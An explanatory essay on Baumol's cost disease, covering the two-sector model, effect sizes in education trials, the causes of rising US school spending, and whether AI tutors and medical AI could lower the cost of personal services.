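# Will AI end Baumol's cost disease in education and other personal services?

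## What cost disease is, and what it would mean to end it

Cost disease is the rise in a service's cost, relative to other things people buy, when its productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's but its wages keep pace. William Baumol and William Bowen, two Princeton economists, described it in the mid-1960s while studying why theatres and orchestras kept running short of money. Their stock example is the string quartet. In their 1966 book on the performing arts, excerpted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observe that a live performance of a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players three hours of combined work, and that nobody has managed it with much less. Carmakers, meanwhile, kept reducing the hours of work needed to make a car.

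In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High*, the economists Helland and Tabarrok (2019) calculated the labour cost of performing Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, first performed in 1826. A performance took four people 40 minutes, or about 2.66 hours of work, in both 1826 and 2010. Over that period, the average American production worker's hourly wage rose from $1.14 to $26.44, after adjusting for inflation. At those wages, the labour in one performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, 23 times as much. Musicians do not earn production workers' wages, but using their actual pay would change the dollar figures more than the ratio.

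A string quartet costs more than it once did because its players could earn more in other work, not because they play slower or worse. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that a quartet needs its cellist as much as a chip maker needs assembly workers, so it has to pay her enough to keep her from leaving music for a better job. A quartet that still offered 1826 wages would soon lose a player. The chip maker can cover higher wages by making more chips per hour, but the quartet can't offset them this way.

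Baumol knew this was a simplification. In his 2012 book on cost disease, excerpted in Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, he recalls that Mozart spent six days travelling from Vienna to Frankfurt for a performance in 1790, a trip that now takes about six hours including the wait at the airport. So even live music has saved some labour. Recordings are a more serious objection. One studio session can reach millions of listeners for no extra playing, which looks like a huge rise in productivity. Helland and Tabarrok answer that a recording is a different product. A concert ticket costs about $100 and a download of the same piece costs $10 or nothing, a gap that would be strange if listeners considered the two interchangeable. Someone who stays at home with the recording has replaced an expensive service with a cheap good, while a live performance still takes as many hours as it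 ever did.

### Productivity, unit cost and personal services

Labour productivity is output per hour of work, with quality counted as part of output. Unit cost is the cost of producing one unit of a service, and the unit can be a lesson, a consultation or a given gain in learning. If wages are the only expense, the two are linked by a division:

unit cost = hourly wage ÷ output per hour

If a teacher earns $40 an hour and has 25 children in the room, an hour of teaching costs $1.60 per child. If her wage doubles over a generation because wages everywhere have doubled, and the class stays at 25, the same hour costs $3.20 per child. To bring it back to $1.60, she would have to teach 50 children, and the difficulty is teaching them as well as she used to teach 25.

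Baumol called the activities most prone to cost disease the personal services. These reach a person largely through another person's time, and include teaching, medical care, therapy and the care of children and old people. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967), which turned the quartet example into a formal model, explains what sets them apart. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours went into it, so the factory can cut those hours year after year without the customer objecting. In a personal service, the labour is more or less what the customer is paying for. Teaching was Baumol's "clear-cut example", because people treat class size as a sign of quality. He noted that parents still worried when elementary school classes approached 50 pupils, even though teaching machines and closed-circuit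 television already existed. He presented the division as a matter of degree, with many activities in between.

Measuring the quality of teaching by teacher hours per pupil is slightly circular. Any saving of teacher hours then counts as worse teaching, so teaching can never become more productive. If a class grew to 50 and every child learned as much as before, the measure would still show a decline in quality. Avoiding this problem requires a separate measure of what the pupils learned.

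Bowen (2012), in *Costs and Productivity in Higher Education*, defined productivity as the ratio of outputs to the inputs that produce them, and complained that both are "maddeningly difficult" to measure in education, which has no standardised product. An "output enhancing" change improves the ratio by giving more or better results from the same resources, while an "input conserving" change gives the same results from fewer. Bowen thought that information technology had greatly enhanced universities' output over 25 years, but that little of this showed up in cost per student. For instance, searchable journal archives saved scholars huge amounts of time, but no university responded by raising their teaching loads, an idea he dismissed with "unimaginable!"

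### How researchers measure a gain in learning

Schools' output is usually measured by test scores. These leave out much of what parents want from a school, but they can be compared across programmes and make experiments possible.

The most trusted kind of experiment is the randomised trial. Researchers take a group of pupils, say 1,000, and randomly assign 500 to the new programme while the other 500 carry on as usual. (Often they assign whole classes or schools instead.) Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out alike in ability, motivation, home background and everything else, apart from chance differences that tend to shrink as the groups get bigger. If the pupils in the programme then score higher on a test, the programme is the likely reason. If pupils chose for themselves, the keener ones would tend to sign up, and researchers would credit the programme with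 the effects of their keenness.

Trials use different tests, so their raw score differences can't be compared directly. Researchers therefore divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread, and call the result an effect size. If a test has a standard deviation of 100 points, and pupils in the programme average 510 while the others average 500, the effect size is 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 0.2 SD moves her to about the 58th.

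Whether 0.1 SD is a lot depends on the comparison. An old rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, which would make 0.1 negligible. But Cohen based those figures on social psychology experiments, mostly on American students in higher education, as the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, has pointed out. The education researcher Matthew Kraft (2020) looked instead at almost 750 randomised trials of education programmes. The median effect was 0.10 SD, and on that basis he proposed calling anything under 0.05 small and anything over 0.20 large. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of the effects on standardised tests fell below 0.05. Kraft suspects that the true share is higher, because failed trials are less likely to be published. So 0.1 SD is about what a typical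 education programme achieves.

An effect size doesn't include cost, however, and cost disease concerns cost as well as results. If one programme raises scores by 0.2 SD for $1,000 a pupil and another raises them by 0.1 SD for $100, the first has the larger effect but costs five times as much per 0.1 SD ($500 against $100). Using the cheaper programme twice may not match the expensive one, because the second round may not add another 0.1 SD. If it doesn't, the cheaper programme can't replace the expensive one, whatever its price.

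### Three things that "ending" cost disease could mean

People who say that a technology will cure cost disease may have any of three outcomes in mind, and one can easily happen without the others. They may mean that the cost of a given amount of learning or care will drop once, which takes a one-off gain in productivity. They may mean that this cost will stop rising relative to other goods, or keep falling, which takes continuing gains. Or they may mean that total spending on the service will fall, which is how a finance minister is likely to understand the claim.

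Suppose a town buys tutoring for 1,000 pupils a year. Each pupil gains 0.1 SD at a cost of $100, all of it wages, so the town spends $100,000. Wages rise by 2% a year everywhere, and the prices of other goods stay flat.

Suppose first that new software lets each tutor handle twice as many pupils, with each pupil learning as much as before. The unit cost falls to $50. The lower price attracts families who had not used tutors before, and the town now tutors 2,500 pupils for $125,000, a quarter more than it used to spend. If nothing improves after that, wages keep pushing the unit cost up by 2% a year, and in 35 years it is back at $100 and still rising.

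Now suppose there is no such leap, but tutors get 2% more productive every year, in step with their wages. The unit cost stays at $100. Cost disease in the strict sense is over, even though the price never fell. The total bill can still grow, because a town that gets richer every year may well choose to tutor 1,500 pupils.

Spending can fall even while cost disease continues. If productivity doesn't change, the cost per pupil reaches about $110 after five years, 10% more than at the start. If the council then caps the scheme at 800 places, it spends about $88,000, 12% less than at the start.

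Baumol's claim was about the long-run trend. He allowed for "sporadic" jumps in the productivity of services, and he wrote in 1967 that efforts to offset the rising costs might succeed for a while but were in the long run "merely palliatives". A single leap, even a very large one, is therefore compatible with his theory. Halving unit cost every 35 years equals a steady gain of 2% a year, so a service that kept making such leaps would, for practical purposes, no longer have cost disease. But after only one leap, the evidence would look the same whether or not more would follow.

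The relative rise could also stop for a bad reason. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options in 2012, Baumol pointed out that cost disease comes from unequal productivity growth, so it would vanish if productivity stopped growing everywhere, but poverty would then be far worse. He thought society could keep its schools and hospitals without curing the disease. He projected that if recent trends continued, health care would go from 15% of the average person's income in 2005 to 62% in 2105, and people would still be able to buy more of everything else because their incomes would have grown so much. Helland and Tabarrok call the effect a blessing, since the quartet has become costlier without becoming less affordable. This is right about society as a whole, but less comforting to a family whose income has not kept up. Baumol accepted that some of the money would probably have to pass through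 governments, "with all the political problems that entails".

Lower spending is the outcome that technology is least certain to bring. In 2026, the consulting firm PwC forecast that medical costs in the American employer insurance market would rise by 9% the following year. According to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026), one of the largest drivers was AI software that documents care more thoroughly, which lets hospitals and doctors bill for more complex cases. PwC attributed the increase mainly to how providers coded their patients and what insurers paid per claim, rather than to people getting more treatment. A better tool thus raised the price for payers, whatever happened to providers' own costs. The health technology assessor PHTI, which has reviewed more than 60 digital products for chronic conditions, likewise reports that efficiency gains do not automatically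 lower costs, in large part because of how Americans pay for care.

### Why AI reopened the question

People hoped for a technological fix long before language models. Baumol wrote about teaching machines in 1967, and in 2012 Bowen devoted a lecture to whether online courses could be at least part of a fix. A televised lecture or an online course could deliver an explanation to any number of pupils very cheaply, but it could not read a pupil's half-right answer, work out where she went wrong, and keep responding for as long as she had questions. Only a person could do that, and a person's time is what becomes more expensive in cost disease.

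An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to explain, question and give feedback to a learner in conversation, and each exchange costs almost nothing. Much of a medical consultation is also talk, and in a speech published as *Can AI reduce the price of healthcare?* (2025), the Peking University economist Gordon Liu discussed whether AI might slow medical inflation. Baumol said in 1967 that class sizes would stay within their limits short of "a complete revolution in our approach to teaching", and cheap conversation with software is the first plausible candidate for such a revolution in a long time.

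AI may still be more like recorded music than like a change that lets a quartet play with fewer musicians. Recordings made it nearly free to hear Beethoven, but live performances kept getting more expensive. If AI tutors have the same effect, the cost of learning some things will fall sharply while the price of an hour with a teacher keeps rising. How much that matters will depend on how often pupils need the teacher.

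## How uneven productivity growth makes services dearer

Baumol's 1967 paper explains the rising price of the quartet using a model economy with two sectors. Output per hour of work grows at a steady rate r in the progressive sector, while in the other sector it never changes. Baumol added three assumptions to keep the algebra short: labour is the only cost, everyone earns the same hourly wage, and that wage rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. He admitted that the first was "patently unrealistic". He defended the equal wage by arguing that a trade cannot pay less than others indefinitely unless it is disappearing.

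### The two-sector model

Suppose the stagnant sector gives lessons and the progressive sector makes lamps. An hour of work produces a lessons, and always will. It produces b lamps at the start and b × e^(rt) lamps after t years, where e^(rt) is the factor by which something grows in t years at rate r. (At 2% a year, this factor reaches 2 after about 35 years.) The hourly wage starts at W and grows by the same factor. Dividing the wage by output per hour gives the unit costs after t years:

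cost of a lesson = W × e^(rt) ÷ a

cost of a lamp = W × e^(rt) ÷ (b × e^(rt)) = W ÷ b

Lamp makers' output rises exactly as fast as their pay, so the growth factor cancels out of the cost of a lamp. Teachers' pay rises too, but their output does not, so the cost of a lesson rises without limit. Measured in lamps, a lesson costs (b ÷ a) × e^(rt), which grows at rate r.

Suppose an hour's work produces one lesson or one lamp, and the wage is $20, so each costs $20. After 35 years of 2% annual growth in both wages and lamp makers' productivity, the wage is $40 and a lamp maker makes two lamps an hour. A lamp still costs $20, but a lesson now costs $40. If the wage had stayed at $20, a lamp would cost $10 and a lesson $20, so a lesson would still cost two lamps. The assumed rate of wage growth therefore affects only the general price level. The result doesn't depend on inflation, waste or greed,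 and Baumol (1995) wrote in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* that "there is no guilty party here."

The quantity of lessons sold depends on how buyers respond. If they keep splitting their money between lessons and lamps in the same proportions, the number of lessons per lamp halves every 35 years and approaches zero. Baumol thought that stately houses had already declined in this way, and that handmade furniture, made-to-measure clothes and haute cuisine were becoming a small luxury trade. By contrast, most families kept paying for higher education because many attractive jobs required a degree.

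Now suppose that society insists on keeping the same mix, say one lesson for every four lamps. Each time lamp makers double their productivity, the number of teachers per lamp maker has to double too. With 100 workers, 20 of them teaching at the start, this is what happens:

| Year | Cost of a lesson, in lamps | Workers teaching (= lessons per hour) | Lamps per hour | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
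| 0 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 1.6% a year |
| 35 | 2 | 33 | 133 | 1.3% a year |
| 70 | 4 | 50 | 200 | 1.0% a year |
| 105 | 8 | 67 | 267 | 0.7% a year |
| 140 | 16 | 80 | 320 | 0.4% a year |

If K is the starting ratio of teachers to lamp makers (here 0.25), the teachers' share of the workforce after t years is K × e^(rt) ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt)), which rises towards 100%. Only the lamp makers become more productive, so total output grows at r times their share of the workforce. With r at 2%, growth falls from 1.6% a year at the start (2% × 80%) to about 1% after 70 years (2% × 50%).

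The constant mix roughly describes what happened in the United States. In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, Baumol compared physical quantities of services, such as students graduated, concerts attended and tons of rubbish removed, with the numbers of watches, shoes and shovels manufactured. The ratio of services to goods had, if anything, fallen slightly, even though services took up a growing share of the nation's working time.

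Baumol's conclusion that growth must fade towards zero is more contested. The economist Nicholas Oulton argued in *Must the growth rate decline* that it holds only if every industry sells its output to final consumers. Financial and business services, which had been expanding fast, sell much of their output to other firms, so improvements in them also make those firms more productive. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi built a model in which stagnant industries never take over the economy, and future slowdowns are no larger than past ones. Neither objection challenges Baumol's explanation of why lessons become relatively more expensive.

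### When the service improves too

In practice, productivity in services usually grows a little. If output per hour grows at a rate r in lamp-making and g in teaching, the cost of a lesson measured in lamps grows at r − g. With productivity growth of 2% a year in lamps and 0.5% in lessons, the relative cost rises by 1.5% a year and takes about 47 years to double. If lessons also improve by 2% a year, the relative cost doesn't rise. Vincent shows in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* that the same holds for any number of sectors, with unit costs rising wherever productivity grows more slowly than in the progressive sector that determines wage growth.

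Small differences in productivity growth add up over long periods. Baumol estimated that the number of watches a worker could make in a year had risen more than a hundredfold over three centuries. A hundredfold rise over 300 years is only about 1.5% a year. Violinists' productivity had probably not even doubled, even though jet flights got them to concerts sooner. A concert should therefore cost at least 50 times as many watches as it once did.

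The economist William Nordhaus tested the rule on American industry accounts for 1948 to 2001. When an industry's productivity grew one percentage point more slowly than another's, its relative price rose about one point faster, as the formula predicts. Individual services fit the rule less neatly. From 1948 to 1992, American doctors' prices rose by more than 5.5% a year while consumer prices rose by 4%, so the price of a visit roughly doubled in real terms. To show that greed was not the cause, Baumol pointed out that doctors' median income fell somewhat in real terms between 1975 and 1988. But that fall is also a problem for his model, in which a service becomes dearer because its workers' pay rises. In those years, prices must have risen because practices' other costs rose or because each doctor treated fewer patients.

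### What a single saving buys

Suppose a lesson takes a teacher 80 minutes, counting preparation and marking, and new software reduces this to 60 minutes with no loss of quality. At $45 an hour, the labour in the lesson falls from $60 to $45, a saving of 25%. If wages then rise by 2% a year while lamps stay at the same price, the labour costs $60 again after a little over 14 years, so the software has only postponed the problem. If productivity elsewhere, and wages with it, grew by 4% a year instead, the saving would last only about seven years.

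Halving the labour, as in the earlier example of the town's tutors, offsets 35 years of rising costs, and cutting it by three quarters offsets 70. A 14-year delay would help a school system, but stopping the rise permanently would take another saving of the same size about every 14 years.

In 1967 Baumol thought that such a sequence was impossible in most services, including retailing. Self-service, supermarkets and prewrapped goods had all raised shop workers' productivity, but he still placed retailing in the stagnant sector because he thought an activity's technology determined "quite definitely" whether its productivity would grow slowly or fast. By the mid-1980s he listed retailing, along with catering and telecommunications, among the services that information technology had made more productive. Services can therefore change category, although in 1995 Baumol could say that most of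 the activities that had lagged a century earlier still did.

### Services that are only partly human

Most services include more than human time. A tutoring company also pays for premises, textbooks and record keeping, and a hospital pays for scanners. In *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) introduced the term "asymptotically stagnant" for a service that combines a part that keeps getting cheaper with a human part that doesn't. As the first part gets cheaper, it makes up less of the bill, so further savings on it matter less. In their words, the improving part is "innovating itself out of its cost-dominating position" (quoted in Asymptosis' *Asymptotically Stagnant Activities*). Growth economists call the part left behind a weak link.

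A service might cost $100, of which $40 pays for human time. If the other $60 became free overnight, the largest possible saving on that part, the service would cost $40. With wages rising by 2% a year, it would cost $100 again in about 46 years.

In practice the technical part would get cheaper gradually, and then the early years can be misleading. If it becomes 10% cheaper every year while wages rise by 2%, the bill looks like this:

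| Year | Technical part | Human part | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60.0 | $40.0 | $100.0 | 40% |
| 10 | $20.9 | $48.8 | $69.7 | 70% |
| 20 | $7.3 | $59.4 | $66.7 | 89% |
| 30 | $2.5 | $72.5 | $75.0 | 97% |
| 50 | $0.3 | $107.7 | $108.0 | almost 100% |

This service's cost falls by 3.5% a year for the first decade, reaches its lowest point around year 17, and then rises, even though the technical part is still improving just as fast. Someone looking at it in year 10 might wrongly conclude that its cost disease was over.

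Baumol gave two real cases. In television, transmission became so cheap that live performance took up more and more of the budget, and broadcasting costs ended up rising about as fast as those of live performance. In computing, he cited estimates that the "handicraft component", mainly writing software, rose from perhaps 20% of budgets to about 80% during the 1970s as hardware prices collapsed. Language models now write a great deal of software, so work that resists automation in one decade may not resist it in another. The 46 years in the example therefore depend on people continuing to do the work that accounts for the $40.

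### Whether the labour is the product

Baumol expected the labour in some services to be hard to reduce because the customer is paying for the labour itself. In his 1995 lecture he separated two obstacles. Some work is hard to standardise. A mechanic, for example, has to find out what is wrong with each crashed car before repairing it. In other work, quality "is, or is at least believed to be," tied to the time a person spends on it. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the customer would mind losing the labour if the result were just as good.

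Customers at a live concert would mind a great deal if it used less labour. A half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians, or two and a half hours of labour, and playing it with three would make it a different piece. The same musicians can play to more people in a larger hall, so productivity can still rise until the people at the back can no longer see or hear.

Most people who get a haircut want shorter hair, and many would accept a machine that cut it as well as a barber. The French economist Jean Fourastié observed in 1949 that barbers served no more clients in 1948 than they had in 1900. The work stayed slow because heads differ and hair is awkward to handle, which are problems for engineers. (Some customers do come for the conversation.)

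A maths lesson is harder to classify. If the aim is for a pupil to understand fractions, the teacher's hour is a means to that end, and software that taught fractions equally well would be a real saving. But a teacher may also keep pupils working when they would rather stop, and notice when one has been upset all week. Experiments can test how much of the learning depends on these things. Parents also treat class size as a sign of quality, but this is partly a belief, which can change.

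A nursery is more like the concert. Looking after a toddler for eight hours takes eight hours, however fast the carer works. Software might take over the register and the messages to parents, but almost the only other way to save labour is to give each adult more children, which most parents would consider worse care.

AI can therefore reduce costs most in services where customers want the result rather than the labour itself. Removing labour that is part of what customers are buying creates a different product, just as recorded music is a different product from a live performance.

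### Why a richer society can still pay

Cost disease never forces anyone to give anything up in the table of lessons and lamps. After 70 years a lesson costs four times as many lamps, but the 100 workers produce two and a half times as many of both. Baumol credited David Bradford with the general point that if productivity is rising in almost every sector and falling in none, people can have more of everything by moving some workers into the slow sector. Bradford had called this a tautology in 1969. In Policy Options, Baumol describes a handwritten note in which the economist Joan Robinson made a related point to him. She regarded labour as the real cost of producing anything, and the hours needed to produce things were falling almost everywhere, only more slowly in some industries than in others. Measured in hours of work, lamps get cheaper and lessons never get dearer.

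Baumol compared the rising price of services to buying a car. If steering wheels got more expensive every year while the rest of the car got cheaper even faster, nobody would say that steering wheels were becoming unaffordable, even if they came to make up 65% of the car's price. Manufacturing's share of the economy shrank for the same reason. The book chapter *Baumol's Cost Disease* points out that factory goods became cheaper relative to services even though factories did not produce less, and it treats manufacturing's smaller share as a consequence of success.

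Baumol's 1995 lecture applied the argument to American figures. If real output of health care and education kept pace with the economy and their prices kept rising as before, health care would go from 12% of national spending in 1990 to over 35% in 2040, and education from under 7% to nearly 30%. He calculated that Americans could still have more than 3.5 times as much of every good and service. That figure is too high, because productivity growth of 2% a year for 50 years multiplies output by about 2.7, and his own 1967 model implies that growth would slow as workers moved into the stagnant services. He acknowledged the slowdown but left it out for simplicity. With both corrections, people still end up with more of everything, but the gain is smaller than he calculated.

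The argument also assumes that the rest of the economy keeps getting more productive, but past performance does not guarantee this, as The Incidental Economist's review of *The Cost Disease*, Baumol's 2012 book, notes. It also leaves out families whose incomes lag behind, because everyone in the model earns the same wage. If a cleaner's pay instead stays at $20 an hour while a tutor's rises from $20 to $40, the cleaner has to work two hours instead of one to buy an hour of tutoring. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in Intereconomics, discusses how poorer households lose access to services as inequality grows.

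### Where AI can act on the model

The pieces of the model combine into a rough formula. If the prices of other goods stay flat, the yearly growth in a service's cost is about:

human share × (wage growth − growth in output per hour) + (1 − human share) × price change of the technical part

For the service that began at $100, this gives 40% × 2% + 60% × (−10%) in the first year, a fall of 5.2%. Once the human share is close to 100%, it gives a rise of about 2% a year.

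AI could change this sum in several places. It could raise output per hour, for instance by letting a tutor teach more pupils just as well. It could shrink the human share by taking over explanation or marking completely. It could also change what teachers and nurses can earn in other jobs, which might make the service dearer. Baumol saw this possibility with computers in the mid-1980s. He wrote that their effects on teaching the humanities and on live theatre were "largely peripheral", but that they raised productivity in much of the rest of the economy and so pushed up the relative price of whatever lagged behind.

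AI could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose it makes teachers 1% more productive every year, a remarkable change for teaching, but also raises productivity growth in the rest of the economy from 2% to 4%. If wages keep up with productivity, which AI may prevent, the relative cost of a lesson will rise by about 3% a year instead of 2% and double in 24 years instead of 35.

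## Why schooling has become more expensive

Helland and Tabarrok report that American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, both in 2015 dollars, while the maths scores of 17-year-olds changed by only about 3% between 1978 and 2012. Spending has kept rising since. In *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education*, Moore and Nelson (2026) report that it was $17,644 per pupil in 2023–24, 3.1% more than the year before after adjusting for inflation.

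Baumol's model roughly predicts a service that costs five times as much and seems no better, because wages rise even though the work takes as many people as before. A string quartet, for example, still has four players. But schools now employ far more adults per child than they did in 1950, and rising wages can't explain the part of the cost increase that comes from the extra staff.

### What the industry accounts show

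The broadest test of the theory is Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which used industry accounts to confirm that slow productivity growth goes with rising relative prices. Buyers cut back as prices rose, and the slow industries' real output fell relative to the others', so assuming a constant mix of lessons and lamps is too generous for the economy as a whole. Outside manufacturing, the fast-improving industries tended to add hours and jobs more slowly. The shift of activity towards the slow industries also reduced overall productivity growth, as Baumol predicted.

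Helland and Tabarrok repeated the price test on 139 industries for 1987 to 2016. They measured productivity as multifactor productivity, the part of an industry's output growth that extra labour, capital, energy, materials and bought-in services don't explain. Prices again rose most where productivity grew least, and the steepest rises were in industries with slow productivity growth and many graduate employees. They also tested two other explanations on the same data. Growth in federal regulation had almost no relation to prices, and market concentration had a weak relation that disappeared when they excluded tobacco and petroleum.

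Some of the link between rising prices and slow productivity growth may come from measurement error. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price rise and understates productivity growth by the same amount. Nordhaus (2002) tried to avoid such problems with a measure he called "well-measured output", which leaves out sectors whose output is poorly measured or measured by inputs. Education is one of the worst-measured sectors, so the industry studies are least reliable for education. Data on what schools bought with their money are better evidence.

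### Higher pay or more adults

In 1949–50, public schools had one employee for every 19.3 pupils, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Staff employed in public elementary and secondary school systems*. By 2013 they had one for every 8.1, or 2.4 times as many adults per child. Spending per employee rose 2.3 times over the same years. If only the staffing had changed, schools would have spent about $5,500 per pupil in 2013. If only the cost of each employee had changed, they would have spent about $5,300. Multiplied together, the two give the actual $12,673, so hiring and dearer staff each account for about half of the rise. (The hiring half is probably a little too big, because many of the new employees were aides, who earn less than teachers.)

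Helland and Tabarrok give hiring a smaller role. They calculate that it explains only a quarter of the increase in spending between 1980 and 2007, when spending doubled and staff per 100 pupils rose from 10 to 12.5. Their figure is lower mostly because their comparison starts in 1980, after schools had done most of their hiring.

A longer record shows a similar split. In *Understanding the Twentieth-Century Growth in U.S. School Spending* (1997), Hanushek and Rivkin found that real spending per pupil grew by 3.5% a year from 1890 to 1990, about a 31-fold increase. They traced the growth to higher pay for teachers, fewer pupils per member of staff, and more spending outside the classroom. According to a summary of their results in Reason's *Student Fees* (1997), teachers' real wages more than quintupled over the century, which leaves a factor of about six for everything else.

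Schools hired some of the extra staff because lawmakers required them to teach many disabled children whom they had once turned away. Hanushek and Rivkin found that teaching these children had a disproportionate effect on spending, but that most of its growth in the 1980s came from other sources. Cost disease didn't force schools to hire more staff, since rising teacher pay gives them a reason to employ fewer teachers.

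The money has gone to different things in recent decades. These are figures from the National Center for Education Statistics for day-to-day spending per pupil, in 2024–25 dollars:

| | 1990–91 | 2022–23 | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $7,642 | $9,424 | $1,782 | 30% |
| Employee benefits | $1,955 | $4,103 | $2,148 | 36% |
| Purchased services | $943 | $2,227 | $1,284 | 22% |
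| Supplies and other | $1,092 | $1,799 | $707 | 12% |
| Total | $11,632 | $17,553 | $5,921 | 100% |

Spending on salaries per pupil rose by 20% between 1990–91 and 2018–19, while the number of employees per pupil rose by 19%. The average salary therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the extra salary spending went to employing more people. Spending on benefits more than doubled. Benefits include health insurance, so schools have been paying for the rising cost of medical care. They also include pension contributions, part of which covers pensions that were promised in earlier years but not funded at the time.

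Schools have kept hiring even though enrolment has started to fall. From 2015 to 2025, enrolment fell by 1.9% while staff grew by 11.8%, according to figures from Georgetown University's Edunomics Lab cited in California Insider's *Why Public Schools Have More Staff, Fewer Students*. Staff per pupil therefore rose by about 14%, although temporary federal relief money after the pandemic paid for some of the additional staff.

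### Teachers' pay has fallen behind

US public school teachers' pay has fallen behind that of other graduates, which fits poorly with Baumol's model, where teachers' pay keeps up with pay elsewhere. *The teacher pay penalty remained high in 2025*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, reports that teachers' average weekly pay after inflation fell from $1,569 in 1996 to $1,472 in 2025, while other graduates' pay rose from $1,861 to $2,396. After adjusting for age, education, state and similar differences, teachers earned 6.1% less than comparable graduates in 1996 and 25.2% less in 2025. Including teachers' better benefits narrows the 2025 gap to 14.5%.

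The size of the pay gap is open to dispute, because two people of the same age with the same level of degree may have different options outside teaching, but the trend is harder to dispute. Helland and Tabarrok's claim that teachers earn a normal wage for their skill and education was easier to defend for 1996 than it is now.

Much of the change concerns women. In 1960, female teachers earned 14.7% more than comparable women in other jobs, but in 2025 they earned 20% less. Most other professions once shut out educated women, which gave schools a nearly captive supply of them. As those professions opened up, women's alternatives improved faster than teachers' pay did. In the working-paper version of *Understanding the 20th Century Growth in U.S. School Spending*, Hanushek and Rivkin had already linked the rises in teachers' pay to competition for women in particular.

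Baumol thought pay could lag behind indefinitely only in disappearing trades. Teaching is clearly not one of them, but thirty years may not be long enough to refute him. Schools can avoid raising pay for a long time by hiring weaker applicants or leaving some posts vacant, which lowers the quality of teaching but doesn't appear in budget figures. Schools also spent money on more staff instead of higher pay. With 1990 staffing, the 2018 salary budget would have paid every employee about 20% more.

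Munoz et al. interpret American data for 1948 to 2017 differently. They think stagnant industries mostly absorb workers whom dynamic industries no longer need, and that wage growth in the dynamic industries has slowed. This explanation may fit low-paid services better than teaching, which requires a degree.

School spending would have risen further if teachers' pay had kept up with that of other graduates. If teachers had received the same 28.8% rise as other graduates since 1996, they would have earned about $2,020 a week in 2025, 37% more than they did. At current staffing, that would add roughly $2,000 a year to spending per pupil. About half of the rise in school spending since 1950 is cost disease in the strict sense, and most of that came early in the period. Since 1990, cost disease has raised spending almost entirely through benefits.

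### Other explanations for the rise

Many economists blame government. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, argues that much of the rise in health and education prices comes from subsidising demand while restricting supply. If the state pays people to buy more of something and limits who may provide it, the subsidy mostly raises prices. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, named this combination "cost disease socialism" in 2021. Kling acknowledges that health spending has grown at about the same rate in most rich countries, which counts against his explanation if their policies differ. But he adds that patients pay little out of pocket in most of these countries, so the policies may be less different than they look. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts Helland and Tabarrok's facts but argues that government greatly amplified the Baumol effect,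 because under extreme austerity schools and hospitals would have hired fewer people and paid them less.

Teachers' pay is evidence against the strong version of this argument for schools. If subsidies and restricted entry had mainly pushed up the price of teachers, their pay would have risen relative to other graduates' pay, and it did not. Subsidies could still have paid for the extra adults in schools, and here Helland and Tabarrok's defence is weaker than they suggest. They argue that inefficiency or red tape would have made people buy less education, whereas people bought more. But parents don't pay for public schooling by the hour, so a higher cost gives them little reason to use less of it. Public universities are a better test because their students do pay. Students' share of the cost rose from about 50% to nearly 75% between 2000 and 2015, and enrolment still went up over the long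 run, though loans and grants make this evidence harder to interpret.

Restricted supply is a better explanation in the case of doctors. Their real incomes roughly tripled between 1960 and 2016, even though the number of doctors per person more than doubled. Average incomes rose by half over the same period.

Critics of public schools more often blame administrators, but staffing data only partly support them. Teachers fell from 70% of all school staff in 1949–50 to 48% in 2018, while the combined share of district administrators and principals barely changed, from 5.9% to 5.7%. The growth was in classroom aides, who went from about 57,000 in 1969–70 to 826,000 in 2018, and in support staff, a group that includes office staff as well as people who work directly with pupils. Dismissing every principal and senior official would cut a district's staff by about 4%. Administration's share of spending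 at public universities was also stable, staying between 15.7% and 17% from 1980 to 2014.

The extra staff have probably improved schooling somewhat, but nobody has found a gain large enough to justify five times the spending. Average test scores give little evidence of improvement, though they can hide gains among some groups. A chapter published by the Hoover Institution notes that the gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils narrowed noticeably in the early 1980s, before progress stopped around 1990. Helland and Tabarrok cite research by David Card and Alan Krueger in which people taught in smaller classes earned more as adults.

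Finally, people may want more education and health care as they get richer. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued this for health, on the grounds that an extra year of life is worth more to someone who can enjoy it in comfort. Researchers have tested the idea with oil booms, which make whole regions richer without making local factories more productive. Health spending in those regions rose less than incomes. Nobody in this debate has run the same test on schools, but rising incomes are a natural explanation for the doubling of adults per child, since cost disease alone would predict fewer adults per child.

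### How statistics could miss a gain from AI

Public schools don't charge for teaching, so statisticians can't use prices to estimate their output. American statisticians mostly add up spending on inputs, such as salaries and supplies, and treat the total as output in the national accounts. Measured productivity then can't grow, just as it can't when teacher hours are the measure of quality. British statisticians instead count pupils and adjust the count for attendance and exam results.

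Suppose a school with 200 pupils and 10 teachers introduces an AI tutor. If the pupils learn more with the same staff, neither the input measure nor a plain count of pupils changes, and only a measure adjusted for results would show the gain. If the school instead manages with 8 teachers and the pupils learn as much as before, output per teacher rises by 25%. A count of pupils shows this correctly, but the input measure shows a fall in the school's output. If the pupils learn much less with 8 teachers, the plain count still shows a 25% gain.

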